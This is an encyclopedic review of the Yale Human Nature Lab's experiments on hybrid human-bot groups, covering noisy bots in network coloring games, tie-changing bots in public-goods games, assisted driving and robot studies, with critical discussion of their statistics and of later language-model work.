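# The Human Nature Lab's research on hybrid systems of humans and machines

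## What the program studies and how its experiments are built

The Human Nature Lab is a research group at Yale University directed by Nicholas Christakis, a physician and sociologist who studies social networks. Since the mid-2010s, in one branch of its work, the lab has placed simple machines in groups of people and measured how the machines affect the way people treat one another. The machines have included software players in online games, a talking humanoid robot, and driver assistance in small remote-controlled cars. The lab calls these mixed groups hybrid systems. In these experiments, a bot is a software agent that occupies a position in a network and follows a programmed rule.

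On its web page *Hybrid Systems of Humans and AI Agents*, the Human Nature Lab asks whether simply programmed agents can help people overcome collective action problems, in which individually sensible choices leave the group worse off. The lab calls these agents "dumb AI" and means them to supplement human interaction, in contrast to very capable AI built to replace human thinking.

In *We need to focus more on the social effects of AI*, a December *Economist* essay, Christakis (2023) describes how machines can change the way people behave toward other people, including some who never dealt with the machine. He calls these effects "social spillovers." For example, children who hear adults bark orders at a voice assistant may learn to talk to people the same way. He describes bots that helped groups coordinate and others that made groups selfish. He also cites experiments on delegation by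 Iyad Rahwan's group at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, in which about 5% of people reported dice rolls dishonestly on their own, compared with 88% when an AI agent could decide to cheat for them. Christakis concludes that governments should examine more closely whether AI systems fit human social interests and should provide for more safety testing.

The essay describes the lab's experiments loosely. Christakis writes that in an experiment with 1,024 people, "just a few" free-riding bots turned generous groups selfish. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) reports an experiment with that number of people, but it had no free-riding bots. Its bots always cooperated, except for one version that copied its neighbor's last move, and all but one of the bot conditions had sixteen bots for sixteen people.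 Cooperation collapsed where bots offered players new ties to cooperators, but it also fell in groups without bots. The essay also blames both automatic braking and automatic steering for eroding reciprocity on the road. However, *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) reports that braking assistance alone made people give way more often.

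A claim that machines can help or harm is hard to refute. It also agrees with the wider literature. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, a review from October 2026, concludes that AI does not consistently strengthen or erode cooperation, and that its effect depends on the strategic structure of the interaction, the agent's position in the group and the institutions around it. To be useful, the program therefore has to show which machines help a group and which harm it, and how this depends on where they are placed and how they act.

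### How it differs from neighboring research

Most work on AI assistance examines whether one person does a task better with help. In *Interdisciplinary Case Study*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) give the examples of physicians making difficult decisions and athletes perfecting their game, and say that they are interested instead in groups of people trying to work together. Assistance to individuals can still fall within the program if the researchers measure what happens between people. Shirado's talk *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI* (2025) distinguishes "hybrid social networks", in which bots sit among the people, from "hybrid actors", people who each act with a machine's help. The driving experiments involve hybrid actors, because each driver has an assistant, and the researchers measure whether two drivers take turns giving way.

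A broader field studies how machines themselves behave. Its best-known manifesto is "Machine Behaviour", which Rahwan, Christakis and 21 co-authors published in *Nature* in 2019 and which the Human Nature Lab includes in its list of papers. They proposed studying AI systems empirically, as a class of actors with behavior of their own. In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) called for a "new sociology of humans and machines" that would cover financial markets, Wikipedia and social media as well as the laboratory. They distinguish several reasons why a mixed group may produce different outcomes from a human one: machines act differently from people, people treat machines differently than they treat each other, and the presence of machines changes how people act toward each other. The Yale experiments mostly concern the last of these. Tsvetkova and colleagues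 exclude machine-assisted people and mixed traffic from their review, but the lab's driving work covers both.

### From human-only networks to planted bots

The Human Nature Lab ran network experiments for years before it added machines. In *Experiments with Online Networks*, the lab describes these as temporary artificial societies of real people and reports more than 20,000 participants. Its list of cooperation papers includes studies from 2013 to 2017 on how cooperation spreads, whether a fixed network can stabilize it, and what happens when players can see each other's wealth. In that work, the experimenters could change who was linked to whom and what people saw, but not dictate what anyone did.

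Shirado and Christakis give two reasons for using bots. A bot carries out a strategy exactly, so it shows how a person following the same strategy might affect a group. It is also a prototype of something a designer could put into a real online community. The NOMIS Foundation supported a project from 2019 to 2023 and describes it in *Using Social AI to Modify Collective Behavior in Realistic Networks*. In that project, researchers first test humans on a problem, then add bots and see what changes.

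Before the Yale experiments, Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, put artificial players that contributed everything or nothing into online networks of 24. The Yale researchers went further by varying the bots' rules and positions, and later letting bots influence who was connected to whom.

### A session, step by step

The Human Nature Lab runs its online experiments on Breadboard, which the lab's *Breadboard* (2016) page describes as a platform for designing interaction experiments on networks and recruiting participants. One run with one group is called a session. The best-documented experiment is the coordination game in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017). Players in a network had to pick colors so that no two linked players had the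 same one, and some groups included bots that occasionally picked at random.

Players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for short paid tasks, and nobody could take part twice. According to the supplement to *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments*, each newcomer had to match colors on the screen, play a one-minute practice game against three dummy players, and then answer three questions about the rules and the pay. Anyone who got a question wrong was excluded, though each question had only two options, so someone guessing would pass one time in eight. At 690 seconds, a "Ready" button appeared on every qualified player's screen, and the game began 30 seconds later if enough people had clicked it. If too many had, the experimenters dropped some at random.

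Each player was then randomly assigned to one of 11 conditions and to a position in the network. The software generated a new 20-position network for every session. Players saw only their own color and the colors of their direct neighbors. The task is collective because a player could solve their own part of the problem while a conflict remained elsewhere in the network, out of their sight.

The payment rule determines what kind of social problem a group faces. In the color game, everyone received $2 for showing up and a bonus of up to $3, which shrank until the whole network was free of conflicts and vanished after five minutes. The players all wanted the same result but had trouble reaching it. In the 2020 experiment, where bots offered people chances to make or break ties, players paid out of their own earnings to benefit their neighbors, so they were tempted to be selfish. In the driving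 game, each person earned more by arriving sooner, so giving way cost them money.

Finally, the experiments include sessions with no machines. In 2017 the researchers ran 30 of these with 20 people each, and 20 sessions of each bot condition with 17 people and 3 bots. The bots replaced people, so the networks stayed the same size. Later designs added bots without removing people. In *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups*, Ueshima, Jones and Christakis (2024) attached two bots to groups of 15 people playing a word-search game. This also gave the network extra links, and the researchers warn that those links could explain some of the benefit over games without bots. Comparisons between types of bot avoid this problem because every type adds the same links.

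### Why the session is the unit that counts

People in one session react to each other, so their choices are not independent pieces of evidence. Twenty players stuck in the same deadlock count as one observation of a deadlock. The effective samples are therefore much smaller than the participant counts. The 2017 experiment had 4,000 participants, but the test of any one type of bot compares 20 sessions with 30. Shirado and Christakis chose that size to detect a difference of at least 30% in how often groups solved the game, so the experiment could easily miss smaller effects. The 2020 experiment had 1,024 participants but only eight sessions per condition, few enough for one odd group to shift an average noticeably. The lab also analyzes individual decisions with statistical models that account for resemblance within a session, but this does not increase the number of independent groups.

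Two of the studies in the table below needed physical robots. In the driving study, Breadboard connected online players to robot cars about 65 millimeters long, which the players steered using onboard cameras. In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, 2020), people played a tablet game in person alongside a NAO, a small commercial humanoid robot.

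| Year | Study | Setting | People | Independent groups | Did people know about the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Shirado and Christakis | Breadboard | 4,000 | 230 sessions; 20 per bot condition, 30 without bots | No, except in an extra check |
| 2020 | Traeger and colleagues | In person, robot and tablets | 153 | 51 groups in three conditions | Yes |
| 2020 | Shirado and Christakis | Breadboard | 1,024 | 64 sessions; 8 per condition | No, except in one condition |
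| 2023 | Shirado and colleagues | Breadboard and robot cars | 300 | 150 pairs; 15 per condition | Yes |
| 2024 | Ueshima and colleagues | Breadboard | 1,875 | 125 groups, each playing with and without bots | Not which neighbors were bots |

*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), another driving study, compared physical robot cars with virtual ones in 120 pairs.

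### What the design choices buy and cost

The bots follow rules that can be stated in a sentence or two. Ueshima and colleagues deliberately used simple bots instead of large language models so that they could fully control the intervention, see clearly what each bot was doing, and learn about human creativity instead of AI capability. However, findings from such simple bots do not automatically carry over to agents that converse, remember and adapt, which are the kind most people now meet.

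Bots also act on local information, as the human players do. If a bot can help a group without an overview of it, deploying the bot doesn't require a central authority. The experiments apply this limit somewhat loosely, though. The 2020 bots could suggest partners beyond the people they were linked to, and the two word-search bots passed words to each other across the network, which the human players could not do.

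The experiments typically use few bots, such as three in a network of 20. Most links are still between humans, which makes any effect on the whole group more striking. The main 2020 experiment used one bot per person, but each bot had only one tie, and human–bot ties made up 11.8% of all possible connections.

The researchers use stylized games so that they can attribute a difference in outcome to the machine alone. Shirado and Christakis acknowledge that this sacrifices realism and breadth. They limited networks to 20 people to keep the games tractable, fixed the links between players, and left out sanctions and other institutions. Recruiting workers online makes hundreds of sessions affordable, but the experimenters cannot watch the participants or be certain that one person sits at each screen, and they draw only on people who take such jobs. Because the research depends on knowing which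 players are human, Ueshima and colleagues used automated human-verification tests and attention checks to keep out uninvited software.

The most contestable choice in the online bot experiments is that players usually did not know some of their neighbors were programs. Christakis writes that the researchers added bots "surreptitiously". Concealment has a good scientific purpose. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite evidence that people cooperate less when they know they are playing with bots, so hiding the bots lets the experimenter measure the effect of their moves separately from the effect of people's attitudes to machines. But a designer who intends to label the bots needs to know both effects. The lab ran versions in 2017 and 2020 in which players knew about the bots, and the bots still seemed to help in both. These results are encouraging, but with 20 sessions in one version and eight in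 the other, they cannot rule out a moderate loss of benefit.

Concealment also raises an ethical question, even though Yale's human-subjects committee approved these studies and the participants consented to take part in research. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggest that researchers in the field should perhaps deploy covert bots only where such bots already exist, and ensure that they do nothing unusual or harmful. The physical experiments avoid this problem because drivers knew in advance which assistance both cars had, and nobody could mistake the NAO for a person. In the robot study, Traeger and colleagues did deceive participants in a different way, by rigging the game so that every participant failed twice, and explained this afterward.

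### Collaborators and funders

Hirokazu Shirado has been Christakis's main partner in this work. By their account, Shirado trained in robotics in Japan, began working with Christakis in 2011, earned a doctorate in sociology as Christakis's student, and then joined the School of Computer Science at Carnegie Mellon University. He collected the data for the 2017 experiment and ran the driving experiments. Shunichi Kasahara of Sony Computer Science Laboratories in Tokyo contributed analytic tools to the driving work.

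Margaret Traeger was first author on the robot study. Christakis said on the interview podcast The Creative Process that she has since moved to Notre Dame. Her co-authors Sarah Strohkorb Sebo and Brian Scassellati, roboticists at Yale, and Malte Jung of Cornell had already used the same tablet game with her in a 2018 paper. Atsushi Ueshima and Matthew Jones developed the word-search experiment with Christakis. Feng Fu, a mathematician, co-wrote a 2013 paper on one of the human-only network experiments. The lab also lists a 2026 article by Fu, Chen and Christakis on how best to integrate intelligent agents into networks to steer cooperation.

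The software engineer Mark McKnight began working with Christakis at Harvard Medical School in 2009 and helped develop Breadboard, according to the Human Nature Lab's *Mark McKnight* page. Shirado and colleagues credit McKnight and W. Israel with contributing expertise to the remote-driving system.

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation paid for part of the 2017, 2020 and 2023 network and driving experiments. The National Institute of Social Sciences and the US National Institutes of Health also supported the 2017 study, and the NOMIS Foundation supported the 2020 and 2023 studies. A Japanese government science agency helped fund the driving work.

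## Bots that act at random to help a group coordinate

In the 2017 color game, Shirado and Christakis tested whether a few bots that sometimes act at random can help people coordinate. The idea comes from optimization, where a search that accepts only improvements can stop at a solution that is good locally but poor overall, and an occasional random step can help it find a better one. *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments* applies this idea to groups of people.

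The game dates from a 2006 experiment by Kearns, Suri and Montfort. Players choose among green, orange and purple, can change color whenever they like, and have five minutes to remove every clash between neighbors. The software built each network by adding positions one at a time and linking each new one to two existing positions, favoring those that already had many links, so a few positions had six or more neighbors and many had only two or three. Each network had between 6 and 13,824 valid colorings. Six is the minimum because swapping the three colors turns any solution into five others, so the hardest networks had only one solution apart from these swaps.

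### How a group gets stuck

Suppose two linked players, u and v, are both green, and each also has one orange neighbor and one purple neighbor. If u switches to orange or purple, it no longer clashes with v but now clashes with the neighbor of that color. The same is true for v. Neither can reduce its own number of conflicts, so if both switch only when doing so would reduce it, the conflict between them stays.

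If u turns orange by chance, its conflict with v disappears, but u now conflicts with its orange neighbor. If that neighbor has only one other link, its neighbors block at most two of the three colors, so it can end the conflict by switching to a free color. In one of the human-only games, every player had a locally best color after 105 seconds, but a conflict remained.

Every 1.5 seconds, each bot chose a color. Its noise level, which was 0, 10 or 30%, was the chance that it picked one of the three colors at random. Otherwise it chose the color least common among its neighbors, and kept its current color if that was tied for least common. Shirado and Christakis chose 1.5 seconds to match human speed. In a pilot test with 142 people, the median time to click a matching color was 1.59 seconds.

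A bot in u's position would change color only through a random draw. One draw in three lands on the color the bot already has, so at 10% noise the chance of changing at each decision is 0.10 × 2/3, or 1/15. The average wait is 15 decisions, or 22.5 seconds. At 30% noise the chance is 1/5 and the average wait is 7.5 seconds. Once the bot turns orange, only another random draw would turn it straight back, because all three colors are still equally common among its neighbors. That gives its orange neighbor time to react.

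### What the experiment found

Nine of the 11 conditions combined the three noise levels with three placements. "Central" bots took the three positions with the most neighbors, "peripheral" bots took the three with the fewest, and the rest were placed at random. The tenth condition had only people. In the eleventh, three central positions kept fixed colors taken from a known solution, which requires knowing the whole network in advance.

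The table gives the number of games solved and the median time, with unsolved games counted as 300 seconds.

| Placement | No noise | 10% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9 of 20; 300.0 s | 11 of 20; 269.1 s | 10 of 20; 297.3 s |
| Central | 12 of 20; 170.6 s | 17 of 20; 103.1 s | 10 of 20; 298.1 s |
| Peripheral | 10 of 20; 267.2 s | 13 of 20; 159.3 s | 14 of 20; 70.6 s |
| People only | 20 of 30; 232.4 s | | |
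| Fixed colors, central | 18 of 20; 133.1 s | | |

Groups did best with central bots that had 10% noise. These groups solved 85% of their games, compared with 67% for groups of people alone, and their median solution time was 55.6% shorter. A log-rank test, which compares the full distributions of solution times, gave P = 0.015.

Bots in general did not help. Groups solved a smaller share of games in seven of the nine bot conditions than people did alone, and they solved 106 of 180 games (59%) across all nine. None of these shortfalls was statistically significant, but the results gave no reason to expect a gain from adding bots without tuning them. Groups with peripheral bots at 30% noise had the fastest median time, a result that appears in the table but that the article does not dwell on. Twelve of their 20 games ended within 90 seconds, but most of the groups that did not finish early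 did not finish at all, and the difference from people alone was not significant (P = 0.285).

Shirado and Christakis found no significant difference between the 10%-noise bots and the fixed colors (P = 0.675), and concluded that bots with only local information were "equally as effective" as a solution worked out in advance. Twenty games of each kind are too few to establish that the two were equally effective. The results do suggest that local information can help a group considerably, since fixing three colors without knowing a solution would be risky. In simulations, choosing colors at random for the three positions made the network unsolvable 62% of the time.

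The bots seemed to help most where the problem was hardest. In a statistical model that included the number of valid colorings, slightly noisy central bots had less of an advantage as that number rose. If the model uses natural logarithms, its coefficients imply that 10% noise made central bots' groups about 4.7 times as likely to finish at any given moment in a network with 24 solutions, and made no difference at around 230. These figures are very uncertain, because the 95% interval for the key interaction runs from about 3 to 359,000.

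### Effects on people with no bot beside them

The lab's wider claim depends largely on whether the bots changed how people played with each other. Shirado and Christakis counted how often people made "errant" changes, meaning switches that created more conflicts. In human-only games, people made them at about 4% of their opportunities. Those games were solved most often when the best-connected players made a moderate number of errant changes, although this is a correlation in 30 games.

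Bots without noise made the people around them more rigid. They reduced the number of conflicts, but the conflicts that no single player could fix lasted longer, especially around people with a moderate number of neighbors. Bots with 30% noise broke up deadlocks but created so many new conflicts that they unsettled the whole network, including people at its edge. Only central bots with 10% noise reduced both the number of conflicts and the duration of deadlocks. They made well-connected people somewhat more willing to try a bad color, while people at the edge became steadier.

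In the regression behind this account, each additional 10%-noise bot among a person's neighbors was associated with about 20% higher odds of an errant change. People with two neighbors, neither of them a bot, were no more erratic in games with 10%-noise bots than in games with noise-free bots, but their odds of an errant change were about 22% higher in games with 30%-noise bots.

Deadlocks also took up less time on links between people who had no bot neighbor, which is the most direct evidence of a spillover. However, the measure is the total seconds of deadlock in a game, and games that end early have less time to accumulate them. Because the bots were assigned at random, they caused any changes in people's play, but the experiment does not show how much of the faster solution came from those changes and how much from the bots' own moves.

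In *Occasional errors can benefit coordination*, a commentary published alongside the experiment, Gächter (2017) gives the simpler explanation that placement mattered because central bots had more links to people. He also points out that the bots can stand in for human "disruptors", who are willing to try something new without fully understanding the situation. His main reservation is that nobody in the color game lost money by giving up a locally good color, because everyone was paid for the group's result. In a supply chain or a large organization, people often have local rewards to protect, and he proposes testing the bots under those conditions.

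### How strong the evidence is

Only one of the nine comparisons with human-only groups was significant. If bots made no difference and the tests were independent, at least one of the nine would still have a P value below 0.05 about 37% of the time. To guard against this, Shirado and Christakis first tested whether all the conditions were alike and rejected that hypothesis (P = 0.024). But that test does not identify which conditions differ, and the difference could be between two kinds of bot.

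The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each P value by the number of tests, turns 0.015 into 0.135. The researchers also ran a version that adjusts for the number of valid colorings, which is sensible because some networks were much easier than others. That gave P = 0.005, or 0.045 after correction. Of their five tests of this comparison, only the adjusted one stays below 0.05 after correction. Bonferroni is somewhat too strict here because all nine comparisons share the same human-only games. The researchers also had theoretical reasons to expect a moderate amount of noise to work best, though not 10% or central positions specifically.

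Most of the evidence comes from speed. On the counts alone, 17 of 20 against 20 of 30, Fisher's exact test gives a P value of about 0.20. The evidence for central placement by itself is weaker still. The article states that a central location had a significant effect of its own, but the table of results gives P = 0.109 for it. The model does support the combination of central placement and 10% noise (P = 0.019). The experiment gives decent evidence that this combination helped, but much less reason to think that 10% is the right level of noise or that the center is always the right place for bots.

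People also disliked the noise. After each game they rated their satisfaction with their neighbors' actions, and they gave lower ratings when the bots next to them were noisier, even after accounting for whether the group had succeeded. They preferred bots with no noise, which helped less. People couldn't change their neighbors in this experiment, but in a community where they can choose whom to deal with, they might cut off the bots that help the group.

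Shirado and Christakis also tested whether the bots had to be hidden. They recruited 340 more people to play on the same 20 networks that the central 10%-noise bots had used, and marked each bot with a "B" on its neighbors' screens. The typical game took 153.4 seconds, almost 50% longer than the 103.1 seconds with hidden bots. The difference was not significant (P = 0.435), and they treat the two conditions as indistinguishable, but 20 pairs of games are too few to rule out a slowdown of that size. The reported tests compare labeled bots only with hidden ones, so they don't show whether labeled bots are better than no bots.

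Players reacted differently to the labels. One worked more with the human neighbors, assuming the bots roughly knew what they were doing. Another kept changing color to help the bots find a color that suited their other neighbors.

### Simulations of the same idea

In *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*, Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021) looked at why so few noisy bots might make a difference. They simulated networks of artificial agents only and simplified the game to two colors, which let them calculate some results exactly. Fu is a collaborator of Christakis, so the study is not entirely independent of the lab.

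Their smallest deadlock is a six-agent "bowtie" in which two linked agents in the middle each have two outer neighbors. If the middle agents share a color and all four outer agents have the other one, each middle agent has one conflict and would have two if it switched, so neither moves. The deadlock between u and v would not hold here, because these agents choose at random when colors are tied, while the 2017 bots kept their color. Starting from random colors, agents that never act at random except to break ties get stuck in the bowtie with probability 29/120, or about 24%.

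Jones and colleagues then let a fraction *r* of the agents act at random under one of two rules. Under the "randomness-first" rule, which the 2017 bots used, an agent may pick a random color at any time. A random move by any of the six agents can then break the deadlock, so the chance of staying stuck is 29/120 × (1 − *r*)⁶. Under the other rule, agents act at random only when they have a conflict themselves. Only the two middle agents have one, so the chance is 29/120 × (1 − *r*)². With three noisy agents in 20, as in the human experiment, *r* is 0.15, and the chance of staying stuck is about 9% under the first rule and 17% under the second. A few bots therefore help more if they sometimes act at random even when they have no conflict themselves.

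In larger simulations of 50 and 500 agents, the best rule depended on the network. Randomness-first noise mostly hindered coordination where agents had 20 neighbors on average, and no setting of it worked well in large networks with few links. When nearly all agents could be noisy, they did better acting at random only when they were in conflict and their neighbors had not recently changed color. These results support the mechanism but do not reproduce the human finding. The simulated agents had up to 10,000 rounds, while a bot gets 200 in a five-minute game, and over short periods no noisy rule beat the plain one. A third color also makes deadlocks larger and more complicated.

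### What has followed with language models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 2017 experiment. No study seems to have placed language-model agents among people and varied either their noise or their position in the network. In 2024, Ueshima and colleagues at the lab described language models in hybrid systems as an area for future research.

Researchers have used graph coloring to test language models without human participants. *AgentsNet* (2025) has groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents color networks, some of which have hubs, and counts only a complete solution as a success. *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination* (2026) uses the problem because good local choices are not enough to solve it with three colors.

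The nearest evidence from mixed groups concerns the share of agents in the group. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had people and language models describe the same abstract shape over 40 rounds with randomly chosen partners. Agreement was 8.0% higher than in all-human groups when agents made up 12.5% of participants, 23.1% lower when they made up a third, and 14.5% lower when they made up half. At 75%, agreement recovered, but the groups converged on the agents' way of describing the shape. The 12.5% condition contained only three agents, so there is very little evidence for the improvement.

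When the researchers told the agents to stick to their own wording, agreement fell by a further 9.6%, which resembles the trouble with noise-free bots. When they switched to a smaller model, agreement returned to a level close to that of the human-led groups, which fits the lab's view that simple machines can be enough. But these groups had to converge on one answer, while the color game requires neighbors to differ, and random pairing left no central position for an agent. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) likewise varies only the mix, comparing networks made up entirely of people, entirely of agents, and half of each.

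It is also unclear whether a language model could supply the right kind of noise. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), 16 agents searched a grid together. When they were not told to start at random, they chose its exact center in 7,677 of 7,680 opening moves. Telling them to do so raised the average payoff by 9.44 points, a bigger effect than that of the choice among eight network structures. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) studies agents that must each decide whether to take part, without seeing the others' choices, so that the share taking part hits a target. As its title indicates, shared inputs interfere with this. Three bots running on the same model might therefore all deviate in the same way at once. Ordinary code that draws a random number for each bot, as in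 the 2017 experiment, avoids the problem.

*A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a version of the review by Tsvetkova and colleagues, compares the color game with an experiment in which bots trained on human behavior made mixed groups perform worse than groups of only people or only bots. The paper suggests that bots that behave unlike humans may be more useful when a group is stuck.

Every session with bots in the 2017 experiment had three bots in 20 positions, so the experiment doesn't show how the effect changes with the number of bots. Later theory sometimes cites it on this question anyway. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), for example, uses it to support an inverted U, in which a few well-placed AI agents help a group and too many harm it. The lab's own mathematical study, *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into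 network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026), does find that an intermediate share is best, at 40 to 50% of positions in its main example, but it models cooperation instead of coordination and places the bots at random.

Hemmatian and colleagues also conjecture that an AI agent in a central position will push a group toward agreement too early on hard problems unless someone deliberately builds in diversity. Results from the color game are compatible with this, since central bots did best on hard networks when they sometimes acted at random. They propose testing the conjecture by putting either a person or an AI agent in the same position and comparing the results.

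## Bots that change who is connected to whom

Unlike players in the color game, those in the game that Shirado and Christakis used in 2020 could choose their neighbors and had to give something up to help the group.

### The public-goods game

Groups of 16 people played 30 rounds without knowing when the game would end. Each player started with $1.00 and had 4.41 human neighbors on average. In every round a player either cooperated, paying $0.05 per neighbor so that each neighbor received $0.10, or defected, paying and giving nothing. Players had to treat all their neighbors the same way.

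Suppose a player has three cooperating and two defecting neighbors. The player receives $0.30 from the cooperators whether or not the player cooperates. Cooperating costs $0.05 per neighbor, or $0.25 in total, so a player who cooperates earns $0.05 and one who defects earns $0.30. If the player cuts ties to the two defectors, the income stays at $0.30 but the cost of cooperating falls to $0.15, so cooperating earns $0.15. Defecting still pays more, but its advantage shrinks from $0.25 to $0.15. A cooperator loses money whenever fewer than half of their neighbors cooperate.

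After each round, the software randomly picked 5% of the human pairs (about six) and let one member of each pair change the tie between them. That person knew whether the other had just cooperated, and could break an existing tie or form a new one without the other's consent.

### What the bots did

In the sessions with bots, each of the 16 people also had a tie to one bot. In three conditions, the bot offered its human neighbor an extra chance to change a tie with another person, and the neighbor could ignore the offer. "Engaged" bots introduced people to cooperators, and "disengaged" bots helped people drop defectors. All these bots cooperated in every round.

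| Condition | What each bot did | Cooperating in round 1 | Cooperating in round 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Always cooperate | Cooperated, made no offers | Similar decline | |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperated first, then copied its neighbor's last move; made no offers | Similar decline | |
| Random offers | Offered to make or break a tie with a random person | 67.2% | 68.1% |
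| Engaged offers | Offered a new tie to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Disengaged offers | Offered to cut a tie to a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Neither generosity nor retaliation by the bots kept people cooperating. The always-cooperating bots are an important comparison because they gave people as much money as the bots that made offers. Random offers held cooperation steady, which suggests that more frequent chances to change neighbors can prevent the usual decline in cooperation even when the offers aren't targeted.

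### Why introductions to cooperators backfired

An engaged offer connects a defector with a cooperator, and the defector may learn to cooperate. But the defector gains $0.10 a round from the new tie without changing their behavior, while the cooperator pays another $0.05 and gets nothing back. If two more defectors connect to the cooperator in the example above, the cost of cooperating rises to $0.35 and the cooperator loses $0.05 a round. The cooperator cannot refuse the ties and has to wait for a chance to cut them.

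Shirado and Christakis found the same asymmetry in people's decisions. People were less likely to cooperate when they had more neighbors, and more likely to cooperate when more of those neighbors cooperated. These effects roughly cancel when someone gains a cooperating neighbor, but only the first applies when the new neighbor is a defector. Introducing a cooperator to a defector therefore made the cooperator less likely to cooperate and did little to change the defector's behavior.

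Bots that made disengaged offers reversed this. In Shirado and Christakis's supplementary results, they were the only bots in the six conditions that helped cooperators cluster together, and cooperators gradually came to earn more than defectors. Defecting still paid more with any given set of neighbors, but cooperators earned more overall because their neighbors were more likely to cooperate.

### One bot with a mixed strategy

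In a second experiment, eight groups of 16 people each had a single bot with five ties. The bot applied a different rule to each human neighbor, depending on the previous round:

- If the neighbor had defected, the bot dropped them and connected to a randomly chosen cooperator.
- If the neighbor had cooperated but had a defecting neighbor, the bot offered a chance to cut that tie.
- If the neighbor and all of the neighbor's neighbors had cooperated, the bot offered a tie to another cooperator.

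Cooperation was higher than in groups without bots (P < 0.001). The bot eventually made introductions more than half the time. Introductions had badly damaged cooperation in the first experiment, but now the bot offered them only to cooperators whose neighbors all cooperated, so it no longer connected free riders to generous people. In later rounds the bot moved to the edge of the network, and the people sustained cooperation largely by themselves.

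Shirado and Christakis credit the bot's ability to adapt, which is plausible. But they had no condition in which a single bot made only disengaged offers, so the experiment cannot show how much the adaptation added.

### How strong the evidence is

The best-supported result is that disengaged offers kept cooperation from collapsing. In groups that received them, 79.4% of people cooperated at the end, compared with 36.4% in groups without bots, even though the disengaged groups had started slightly lower. The researchers' claim to novelty is that bots can raise cooperation above its starting level, but the evidence for this is weaker. Each condition had only eight sessions, and the disengaged groups happened to start well below the 68.2% average for all six conditions. Measured from that average, the rise is 11.2 percentage points instead of 19.0.

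A paired test of the rise gives P = 0.020, which would be 0.06 after a Bonferroni correction for the three kinds of offer. The researchers' model of individual choices gives P < 0.001, but this overstates the certainty of the result if the model accounts for differences between sessions in the level of cooperation but not in its trend. Both experiments also use the same eight human-only sessions for comparison, so an unusually steep decline in those sessions would make all the bots look better.

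The bots also held a larger share of the actual ties than the 11.8% of possible connections that Shirado and Christakis report for them. That figure, 16/136, counts all 120 possible human pairs plus the 16 bot ties, but most of the human pairs had no tie. With 16 people averaging 4.41 human neighbors, there were about 16 × 4.41 / 2 = 35.3 human ties at the start. The bots therefore held 16 of about 51.3 actual ties, or 31%. The single bot is better evidence that a small presence can matter, since its five ties were about 11% of the initial total.

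### The cost of excluding defectors

Shirado and Christakis describe cutting ties to defectors as decentralized ostracism. The bots suggested whom to drop, and people made the decision. This made the network sparser at first, but by the last round its density was statistically indistinguishable from that of human-only groups. The cooperation rate doesn't show the full cost of having fewer ties, because it measures how many people cooperate, not how much money they give. A cooperator with three neighbors gives them $0.30 in total, while one with six gives $0.60.

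People who defected are worse off, though they may have done so only once or because their own neighbors had exploited them. In the game they lose a few cents, but in a workplace or an online community they could lose contact with the people best able to help them. The researchers also warn that tightly knit clusters might encourage groupthink and echo chambers.

Excluding defectors may not be necessary. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained an AI "social planner" at Google DeepMind to recommend ties in a similar game. It learned to place defectors in small, highly cooperative neighborhoods instead of isolating them. Thirteen groups with the planner finished at 77.7% cooperation, compared with 42.8% in 11 groups whose ties could not change. This comparison overstates the planner's contribution because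 it also includes the benefit of letting ties change. The result still fits the Yale regression, in which people cooperated more when they had few neighbors and most of those neighbors cooperated. The engaged bots offered introductions without limiting the burden on cooperators.

### Stingy bots

A bot can also change who deals with whom without changing any ties. *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks* (Shirado, Hou and Jung, 2023) studied five players arranged in a line. In each of ten rounds, every player had 30 units that they could only give to neighbors, and they earned money from the units they received. Christakis was not an author, but the experiment extends the Yale approach and ran on Breadboard.

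The second and fourth positions in this line are the strongest, and players there always find a partner. The middle player must win over one of these two neighbors, each of whom can also deal with an outer player who has no other possible partner. If each neighbor is equally likely to prefer the middle or the outer player, the middle player has a 50% chance with the first and, if that fails, a 50% chance with the second, which gives a 75% chance overall. The outer players find a partner 62.5% of the time.

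A "stingy" bot in the middle position gives nothing, so its neighbors stop giving to it. This leaves two pairs, each able to exchange fully. In the experiment, which had 496 people in 120 networks, the bot raised average satisfaction from 0.590 to 1.102 on a scale from −3 to 3. Satisfaction rose from −0.425 to 1.356 among players at the ends and fell from 1.619 to 0.806 among those in the strong positions. Average wealth fell from 223.2 to 206.7 units, but the difference was not significant.

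In the second or fourth position, the same bot lowered satisfaction from 0.349 to −0.158. "Reciprocal" bots, which gave away everything in proportion to what they had received, mostly had little effect. They raised satisfaction only in the second or fourth position, a result the researchers had not predicted.

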